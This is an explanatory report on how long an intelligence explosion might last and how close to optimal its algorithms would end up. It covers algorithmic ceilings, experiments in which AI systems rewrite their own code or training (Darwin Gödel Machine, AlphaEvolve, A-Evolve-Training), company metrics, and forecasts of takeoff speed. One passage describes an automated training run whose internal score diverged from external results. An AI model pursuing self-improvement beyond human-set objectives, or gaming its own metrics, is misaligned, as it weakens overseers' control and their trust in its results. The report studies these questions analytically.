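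Algorithmic gains can be very large, as in the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest total. Early methods took time proportional to *n*³ for a list of *n* numbers, and later ones take time proportional to *n*. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) reports that for a million numbers this is a trillion-fold improvement, compared with about 30,000-fold for hardware over three decades. For a thousand numbers, the improvement is only a millionfold, so the gain from a better algorithm depended on scale long before language models.

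It is also a case where progress reached a proven limit. Any correct method has to read every number, because one that it skipped might be large enough to change the answer, so time proportional to *n* is the best possible, apart from a constant factor. Someone extrapolating from the gains just before the linear method would have predicted many more orders of magnitude of improvement, although examining the problem itself would have shown that the limit was near.

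We can't tell from the share of algorithm families without improvement how often progress halted with the algorithms near-optimal. Some families may have had a nearly optimal algorithm from the start, while in others researchers may be stuck or have lost interest.

The comparison with AI is also limited because *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a closely related analysis, includes only exact algorithms, which always give the correct solution to a precisely stated problem. Language models give approximate answers to loosely stated problems. Researchers are much less likely to prove a limit for them, or to remove all the remaining waste with a single discovery.

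### What a past trend shows about the ceiling

Past gains show the minimum by which older methods fell short of optimal, but they don't limit how much inefficiency remains. Efficiency could have tripled every year for a decade whether the remaining possible improvement is two orders of magnitude or twelve.

A fall in *r* over time would be more informative, since *r* has to reach zero at the ceiling. Suppose *r* starts at 1.4 and falls in a straight line, as Davidson and Houlden assume, while efficiency triples each year for ten years. After those ten years, *r* would be 1.0 if the ceiling were still 12 orders of magnitude away, but 0.4 if it were only two orders of magnitude away.

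The estimate for computer vision has an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 2.4, so data of this quality couldn't show the first of these declines, though they might show the second. The record could therefore reveal a nearby ceiling if returns decline gradually, but it can't be used to tell a distant ceiling from a very distant one. If returns stay high until just before the ceiling, the record gives no warning.

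Progress in steps makes it even harder to judge how near algorithms are to optimal. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of all the gains, measured in orders of magnitude. Someone who measured only the improvements to LSTMs before 2017 might have seen real diminishing returns and concluded that little room was left, when those returns reflected the limits of LSTMs. A slowdown among Transformers would likewise leave it unclear whether a better design exists.

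Some parts of AI development do have ceilings that engineers can calculate. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel uses half the chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as fast. AI may well get such parts close to optimal first, because it is easy to check whether a change makes them faster. A faster kernel does the same number of operations in less time, so it would help with the duration test by shortening training, but it would not reduce an optimality gap measured in FLOP.

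## Experiments and laboratory measurements of AI improving AI

AI systems already write faster code for training AI, and a few can rewrite parts of their own programs. But in nearly all published experiments, people choose the goal and how to score progress. In the best-known ones, the underlying language model also never changes. A self-improvement loop that can change only a small part of an AI may run out of improvements while the rest is still very inefficient.

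### A coding agent that rewrites its own program

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a practical relative of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine that tests each rewrite instead of proving that it helps. It is a coding agent, made up of a language model and a scaffold of tools and instructions. The first version had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round has three steps:

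1. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own program.
3. The new version attempts a set of coding tasks, and it joins the archive if it can still edit code.

A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. The share of tasks the system solved on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%, about the same as the best human-designed open-source agent. Among other things, the system had learned to view part of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

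| Test | Language model | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks in several programming languages | o3-mini, as in the run | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The improvements also helped a newer model not used in the run, though they helped o3-mini much less. The gains carried over unevenly between tests. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, but the one that evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. Picking the best of many versions on a small sample also exaggerates progress. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the run, but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

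A control experiment tested whether self-improvement mattered by having the original agent write all the changes, instead of having each new agent change itself. Scores rose early on, but the gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence of feedback, because agents that were better at coding were also better at improving agents, but it isn't evidence of acceleration, since feedback can keep a system improving without speeding up the improvement. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains.

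The run produced a new agent about every four hours on average, so it is a small test of whether quick changes to an AI's scaffold can drive a very short explosion. The changes more than doubled the score in two weeks, far short of the repeated thousandfold gains that a month-long explosion would need. An agent that makes several attempts at each task uses more compute, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a smaller optimality gap.

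Zhang and colleagues kept the language model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing which agent to modify fixed. The model may have been the tightest constraint. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), language models' SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a future system retrain its own model, but they didn't try this because of the cost.

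The Darwin Gödel Machine is a counterexample to El Louadi's claim, in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), that every experiment designed to test self-improvement has produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. One ancestor of its best agent appeared in round 56 and scored worse than its parent, but a later descendant beat every earlier version. El Louadi also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. Scores can't exceed 100%, so these gains have to shrink eventually, even if AI is improving as fast as ever. He makes a stronger point when he says that people still define what these systems search for and how to score it.

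Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, accept that the gains are real but conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached strong self-improvement. They adopt Yampolskiy's distinction between weak systems, which improve within a fixed framework, and strong ones, which improve their ability to improve. The control experiment makes the Darwin Gödel Machine a borderline case, because the agents that wrote the changes got better while the procedure that selected them stayed the same.

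Later systems relax some of these restrictions. As *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to modify by how well their whole line of descendants performs. The original design assumed that the best coders produce the best descendants, so this change makes sense if they sometimes don't. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task, so it doesn't have to wait for a separate round of testing.

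### AlphaEvolve's kernels and matrix multiplication

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that has improved the training of the models it runs on. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. Gemini language models then propose changes, the evaluator tests them, and the best programs go into a database that supplies examples for the next round.

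AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel for large matrix multiplication by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5% of training time, so no speedup of it could have shortened training by more than that. By comparison, if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it rises by 1% about every three days. Like any faster kernel, this one leaves the optimality gap unchanged.

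The other gains were also limited to particular parts of the system. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for Transformers, by as much as 32.5%. It also found a better way of assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. This has the same effect as adding a small amount of hardware, and it can't be repeated many times because idle capacity is limited.

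AlphaEvolve may matter more for how long research takes. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind (2026) later reported that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, which had previously taken people months. The company also regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips, but even with quicker design it still has to wait for factories to make them.

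AlphaEvolve's mathematical results show how hard it is to recognise an optimum. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method from 1969. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that across 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 and matched it for 38. We can't tell from a match alone whether the method is optimal or whether people and AlphaEvolve both failed to find a better one.

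In a similar case, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the best proven upper limit on the exponent for multiplying very large matrices from 2.371339 to 2.371177 (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). They first reformulated an optimisation problem and solved a larger version of it with machine learning techniques. AlphaEvolve then improved their optimisation program, and this improvement accounted for about 40% of the total reduction. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the lower exponent would save only about 0.15% of the steps, even if the constant factors were no worse.

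| Year of result | Upper limit on the exponent | Reduction from previous result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.371866 | – |
| 2024 | 2.371552 | 0.000314 |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 0.000213 |
| 2026, with AlphaEvolve | 2.371177 | 0.000162 |

Each reduction in the exponent is smaller than the one before, but this may reflect the limits of the mathematical technique used rather than an approach to the optimum. Dupont and colleagues note that every improvement in the past 40 years has relied on the same technique, the laser method. The true exponent could still be as low as 2, even though the sequence appears to be approaching about 2.371.

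### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

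The comparison between models is useful because the goal, the starting code and the checks stay the same. The size of the speed-up is less meaningful. Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it isn't a speed-up of real training. The task also isn't a feedback loop, because the faster code trains a small model that plays no part in developing the next version of Claude.

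The results show that judging an optimum by what current researchers find can be misleading. If the 52-fold speedup is correct, Opus 4's solution was at least 17 times slower than necessary. Someone who had seen only a 3-fold speedup from Opus 4 and a 4-fold speedup from a person might have thought little room for improvement was left. The 52-fold speedup may also be near the limit or far from it.

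In another of Anthropic's experiments, Claude agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score had a built-in upper limit. It ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. They devised all the experiments themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

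### Why most loops depend on outside scoring

The general pattern is that self-improvement works best where it is easy to check the results. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They rank scoring methods by reliability:

- formal proof checkers, which never accept a false proof
- tests that run the program, which can miss errors
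- AI judges, which are only as good as their own judgement
- a model's confidence in its own answers.

The strongest examples of self-improvement, including AlphaEvolve, use the first two kinds. Chen and colleagues call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. One person classified all the papers. AI companies publish only part of their work, so the survey may be missing the most advanced loops.

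In one study from the survey, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information, and the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. A single outside check in round three was enough to get them producing new information again. Other self-improvement loops make a model worse. For instance, a model that rewards its own confident answers tends to reinforce the mistakes it is most confident about.

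Chen and colleagues think current evidence shows that fully closed loops degrade, but they add that nobody needs to build one because outside tests and real data are available. How much outside information is enough remains unknown. A long explosion therefore remains possible, though each step may have to wait for data or experiments.

A-Evolve-Training, by Chen and colleagues, is the experiment that comes closest to AI developing its own successor. An AI system ran all the later training of a 30-billion-parameter language model, choosing the data and methods, launching the runs and deciding what to keep. It completed four rounds over several weeks without human help. On a public leaderboard it scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of about 4,000.

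The system's internal score reached new highs while its performance on the external test did not change. The system noticed this and began treating a high internal score as a warning sign. This is an encouraging sign that automated research may be able to correct its own measurements, but people had set the objective and the range of options. The four rounds also took several weeks, much slower than the hourly or daily generations that the shortest explosions would require.

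### Research questions with no fixed score

Much AI research has no automatic test of success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables has changed too much for a model to be reliable.

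Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and internet access. The original papers weren't public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' early ideas resembled the researchers' own, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use.

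However, the agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed problems with rented computers, and the only technical fault that needed a person was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers may have been biased because they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. Still, the scores were low enough that a little bias probably didn't change the outcome. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

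Anthropic has some evidence that models' research judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various models what they would have done next. A Claude judge that could see how each session turned out compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choices. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. In a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

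How much weak judgement limits AI progress depends on where that progress comes from. Anthropic argues that most of it is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. It says ideas like the Transformer appear only every few years. But in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch to Transformers alone brought most of the efficiency gains since 2012. Both can be right if most of the work is incremental but most of the gains come from a few ideas. In that case, agents like these could greatly speed up everyday research and still leave the algorithms far from optimal.

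### What AI companies measure internally

Company records cover far more work than the experiments do, but the companies choose the measures and usually collect the data themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value. People can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, so human review has become a bottleneck.

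In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though the company's own models made the ratings. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are consistent, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and didn't affect the rest, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude presumably helps with the rest too, so the actual speedup could be higher.

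OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. An intern that needs frequent help could still save a lot of time, but these results don't show research speeding up from one model to the next.

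### Applying the duration and optimality tests

None of the evidence here would mark the start of an intelligence explosion if the start is defined as human-level AI or full automation of AI research. Anthropic writes that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at a part of research that full automation requires. If the explosion instead starts when progress doubles in speed, it hasn't started at Anthropic, according to the company's own finding. That finding covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI is close to its fivefold threshold.

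Anthropic says that the length of task AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. That is 1.75 times as fast, but the increase includes the effects of more chips and more spending as well as AI's own contribution. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation also suggested that the feedback from AI improving AI was still too weak to sustain itself.

Davidson and colleagues set the most permissive starting point, when adding AI workers first speeds up progress a tenth as much as adding human researchers. None of these studies measures that ratio. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so it wouldn't be surprising if AI had already crossed the threshold. People can still interrupt the process, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026 by suspending or delaying training.

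There is much less evidence on how near algorithms come to optimal. Most of these systems improved a tool, a kernel or a single training method, and none of the experiments estimated the least compute that general intelligence requires. Systems such as POISE, which Chen and colleagues describe as discovering new algorithms for training language models, are more relevant because a better training algorithm could reduce the compute needed across many tasks.

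Anthropic's agents came closest to a stated limit when they reached 97% in the supervision experiment. But that limit was the performance of a particular model after ordinary training on correct answers, so a better learning algorithm would raise it.

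## Surveys and forecasting platforms on duration

No experiment can yet show how long an intelligence explosion would last, so several groups have asked people what they expect. Most of their questions are about the time between two milestones or how much faster progress would become, and none are about how long it would take for progress to stop.

### The AI Impacts question

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In one question, respondents rate how likely this argument is to be broadly correct: once AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up both technology in general and AI itself, and this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. They choose from five answers, the middle one being "about even chance" (41–60%).

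Further questions concern what will happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that the median answers have hardly changed.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the explosion argument broadly correct? | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
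| Will technological progress be dramatically faster 2 years after HLMI? | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Will AI be vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Number of people answering each question | 213–232 | 339–386 | 281–299 |

The median in the first row stayed at 41–60%, but a slightly more sceptical group of respondents in 2016 would have moved it down a whole band. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 12% of respondents that year thought the argument quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Exactly half therefore chose "about even" or higher. Future of Life Institute puts the same share at 53% for 2023, but with about 300 answers the margin of error is roughly six points, so this may not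 be a real increase. Some of the 53% may also think an explosion less likely than not, because "about even" includes probabilities as low as 41%.

The question's wording limits its use for the duration test. Respondents can agree that feedback "could" speed up progress without expecting it to happen. The question also concerns technology in general, which might speed up much less than AI does. And the five-year limit applies to progress becoming ten times faster, not to the explosion finishing, so someone who expects four years of acceleration followed by fifty years of very fast progress can still agree.

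The questions about AI becoming vastly better than humans come closer to measuring duration. The median chance rises from 10% two years after HLMI to 60% after thirty, so it probably passes 50% after about two decades. An older poll, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), similarly found that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI.

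But the answer could easily have been one decade instead of two if AI Impacts had phrased the question differently. To find out when respondents expected HLMI, it asked half of them how likely HLMI was by certain fixed years, and the other half in what year HLMI would reach certain fixed probabilities. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years, and the second within 17. The questions about what follows HLMI all use fixed years, the version that produced the later dates. Respondents in 2023 also expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but to be able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues take these differences as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

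AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the year by which respondents gave HLMI even odds of arriving moved from 2047 to 2042. Neither Portfolio nor AI Impacts' overview, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives a new result for the intelligence explosion question. The answers predate most of the progress in AI research described in the previous section.

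About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, compared with 15% in 2023. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers said they had seen for themselves that progress beat expectations. Sceptics replied that companies have an incentive to impress investors, and some company researchers admitted that believers are more likely to join.

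These interviews can't show how common each view is, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations. They also provide little information about duration. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time" until the process no longer needs people, and set no time limit. Nearly all participants were willing to discuss such an explosion, but they disagreed widely about how quickly it would happen.

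### Months from AGI to superintelligence

Questions on forecasting platforms address duration more directly. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) covers the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent oracle, an AI that answers questions. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, posted on the same site by a user called casens (2021), covers the time from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. In late October 2025, the median forecast for the second question was 32.6 months, from 332 forecasters.

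For the oracle, the forecasts were as follows:

| Date | Forecasters | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 233 | 5.0 months | 19.1 months | 98 months |
| October 2025 | 240 | 5.0 months | 22.4 months | 159 months |

The spread is more informative than the median because it shows that the forecasters were far from confident about the duration, even to within a factor of ten. In October, the combined forecast was a 25% chance of less than five months and a 25% chance of more than 13 years. In March, it was a 3% chance of less than a day and about a 15% chance of more than 30 years. Interpolating between the quartiles suggests roughly a 40% chance, on either date, that the explosion would last no more than a year.

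Both medians are much shorter than the AI researchers' two decades. The difference is more surprising because HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, which is far more than weak AGI requires, so the time to superintelligence should be longer when measured from weak AGI. One explanation is that AI "vastly better than humans" at everything is a harder target than superintelligence as Metaculus users understand it. Another is that users choose which questions to answer, and people who take a rapid takeoff seriously are probably more interested in this one. Lifland's estimate of a 60% chance of getting from fully automated coding to ASI within three years is much closer to the Metaculus figures than to the researchers' answers.

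Metaculus forecasts are most useful when forecasters can learn from their mistakes, which may never happen here. Casens's question is due to resolve in 2200 and the older one in 2300, which gives people forecasting today little reason to worry about their scores. The oracle question also gained only seven forecasters between March and October 2025, so a few people changing their minds could have caused much of the rise in its upper quartile.

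On Manifold, people trade with play money, and the price of an outcome serves as its probability. In the market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, a takeoff is fast if superintelligence both arrives and causes major disruption within six months of the first AGI. AGI counts as having arrived when experts generally agree that it has. The bar for disruption is fairly low, since mass layoffs or solving a long-standing mathematical problem would be enough.

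At the start of February 2026, the market's traders gave a 20% chance to a fast takeoff before 2030 and an 84% chance to a fast takeoff happening later or never. The 20% combines the chance that AGI arrives in time with the chance that takeoff is then fast. If traders thought AGI had an 80% chance of arriving in time, the 20% would imply that one takeoff in four is fast, but if they gave AGI only a 25% chance, it would imply four in five. The market had only 20 traders, and its prices were inconsistent. The two probabilities above add up to 104%, and traders still gave more than 1% to a fast takeoff before 2025, a date that had already passed.

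### Interviews about the speed-up

For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI would improve in a specific scenario, rather than forecasting distant milestones. In the scenario, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulations, 30 AI copies thinking 30 times as fast replace each human researcher, which raises research labour 900-fold.

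Their five answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. (The geometric mean is the fifth root of the five answers' product, which keeps one large answer from dominating.) These estimates were modest for a 900-fold increase in labour because they expected a shortage of compute for experiments to hold progress back, though AI could use the available compute better by designing better experiments and running smaller ones.

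When the interviewers asked about separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and more small experiments, the combined estimate rose to 14 times. Going through the list may have reminded people of gains they had overlooked, but it may also have led them to count some gains twice. Such gains can overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the savings from individual Transformer components. The interviews don't show which estimate is more accurate.

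Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so they convert the fivefold estimate into a tenfold speed-up of software progress, and the 14-fold estimate into a 28-fold one. They also cite separate interviews by the *AI 2027* team, in which researchers thought having a tenth of the compute would slow them down by 40%. From this figure and other assumptions, the team estimated that automated research would make software progress 21 times as fast.

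These are speeds, and turning them into durations requires an assumption about how long each speed lasts. At the threefold yearly gain used earlier, 12 orders of magnitude of software progress take about 25 years. If software improved at a constant multiple of that rate, the times would be:

| Estimate of overall speed-up | Speed-up in software | Time for 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (lowest answer) | 4 times | 6.3 years |
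| 5 times (geometric mean) | 10 times | 2.5 years |
| 14 times (separate sources) | 28 times | 11 months |
| 20 times (highest answer) | 40 times | 7.5 months |

The researchers estimated the effect of a particular workforce, not how progress would change as that workforce improved itself, so a constant speed is only a convenient assumption. There were also only five answers. Leaving out the highest would lower the geometric mean from 5 to about 3.5, and leaving out the lowest would raise it to about 6.3. The interviewees stressed that they were very uncertain.

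A much larger group gave some support to their view about compute. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey estimated how much AI progress would have been lost if various inputs had been half as large over the past decade. Grace and colleagues report that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have mattered most, and that less effort from researchers was among the inputs that mattered least. If so, multiplying the number of researchers would help less than one might expect. But suspiciously many respondents answered 0% or 100%, so some may have misunderstood the question.

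### A question that covers both tests

The opinion data bear only on the duration test, because none of these questions covers how close the final algorithms would be to optimal. Davidson and Houlden's distance to the software ceiling is their own estimate, made after consulting experts, not a survey result.

Even questions that use the term "recursive self-improvement" set no requirement for how close the algorithms come to optimal. Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* requires three successive gains of at least 5% on a benchmark, with no human help between them. Three 5% gains compound to about 16%, and the cycles can take any length of time. In March 2026, when the market had two traders, it put the chance of this happening before December 2029 at 50%.

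A looser definition makes RSI seem closer still. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers. In the poll, RSI meant that a system helps create a better version of itself, which can continue the process with little human intervention. About 26% of the researchers thought this already existed. They could be right and still think a rapid explosion with near-optimal algorithms is impossible.

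One possible question about the two-part definition is:

> Day 0 is the first day on which AI does at least 90% of the research at the company with the most capable AI, in the judgement of an independent panel. The panel chooses a broad range of intellectual tasks and measures the compute that the best system needs to match top human experts on new tasks from that range. This compute includes training the system and running it on a million tasks, but not discovering the method. The explosion ends at the start of the first 12-month period in which the compute needed falls by less than a factor of three, unless a deliberate halt caused the slowdown. What is the probability of each of these outcomes: (1) the explosion ends within two years of day 0; (2) when it ends, no algorithm of similar length could match the experts on the same hardware with less than a tenth of the compute; (3) both (1)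 and (2) are true?

The thresholds are arbitrary, and a survey could vary them to see how much the answers change. The third part, which asks for the probability of both, is necessary because the first two don't determine it. If someone answers 30% and 20%, the probability of both could be anything from zero to 20%. Multiplying them to get 6% would be a mistake if quick explosions usually end because research has stalled, with the algorithms still far from optimal.

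A platform could settle the first part within about three years of day 0. The second is much harder, because resolving it as yes would require proving a mathematical lower bound. The platform could instead ask whether anyone will find, within the next 20 years, a method that needs less than a tenth of the compute. That question would resolve. If superhuman AI researchers searched for a long time and failed, that would be much better evidence that the algorithms are near optimal than a failed search by people, though a better algorithm might still exist.
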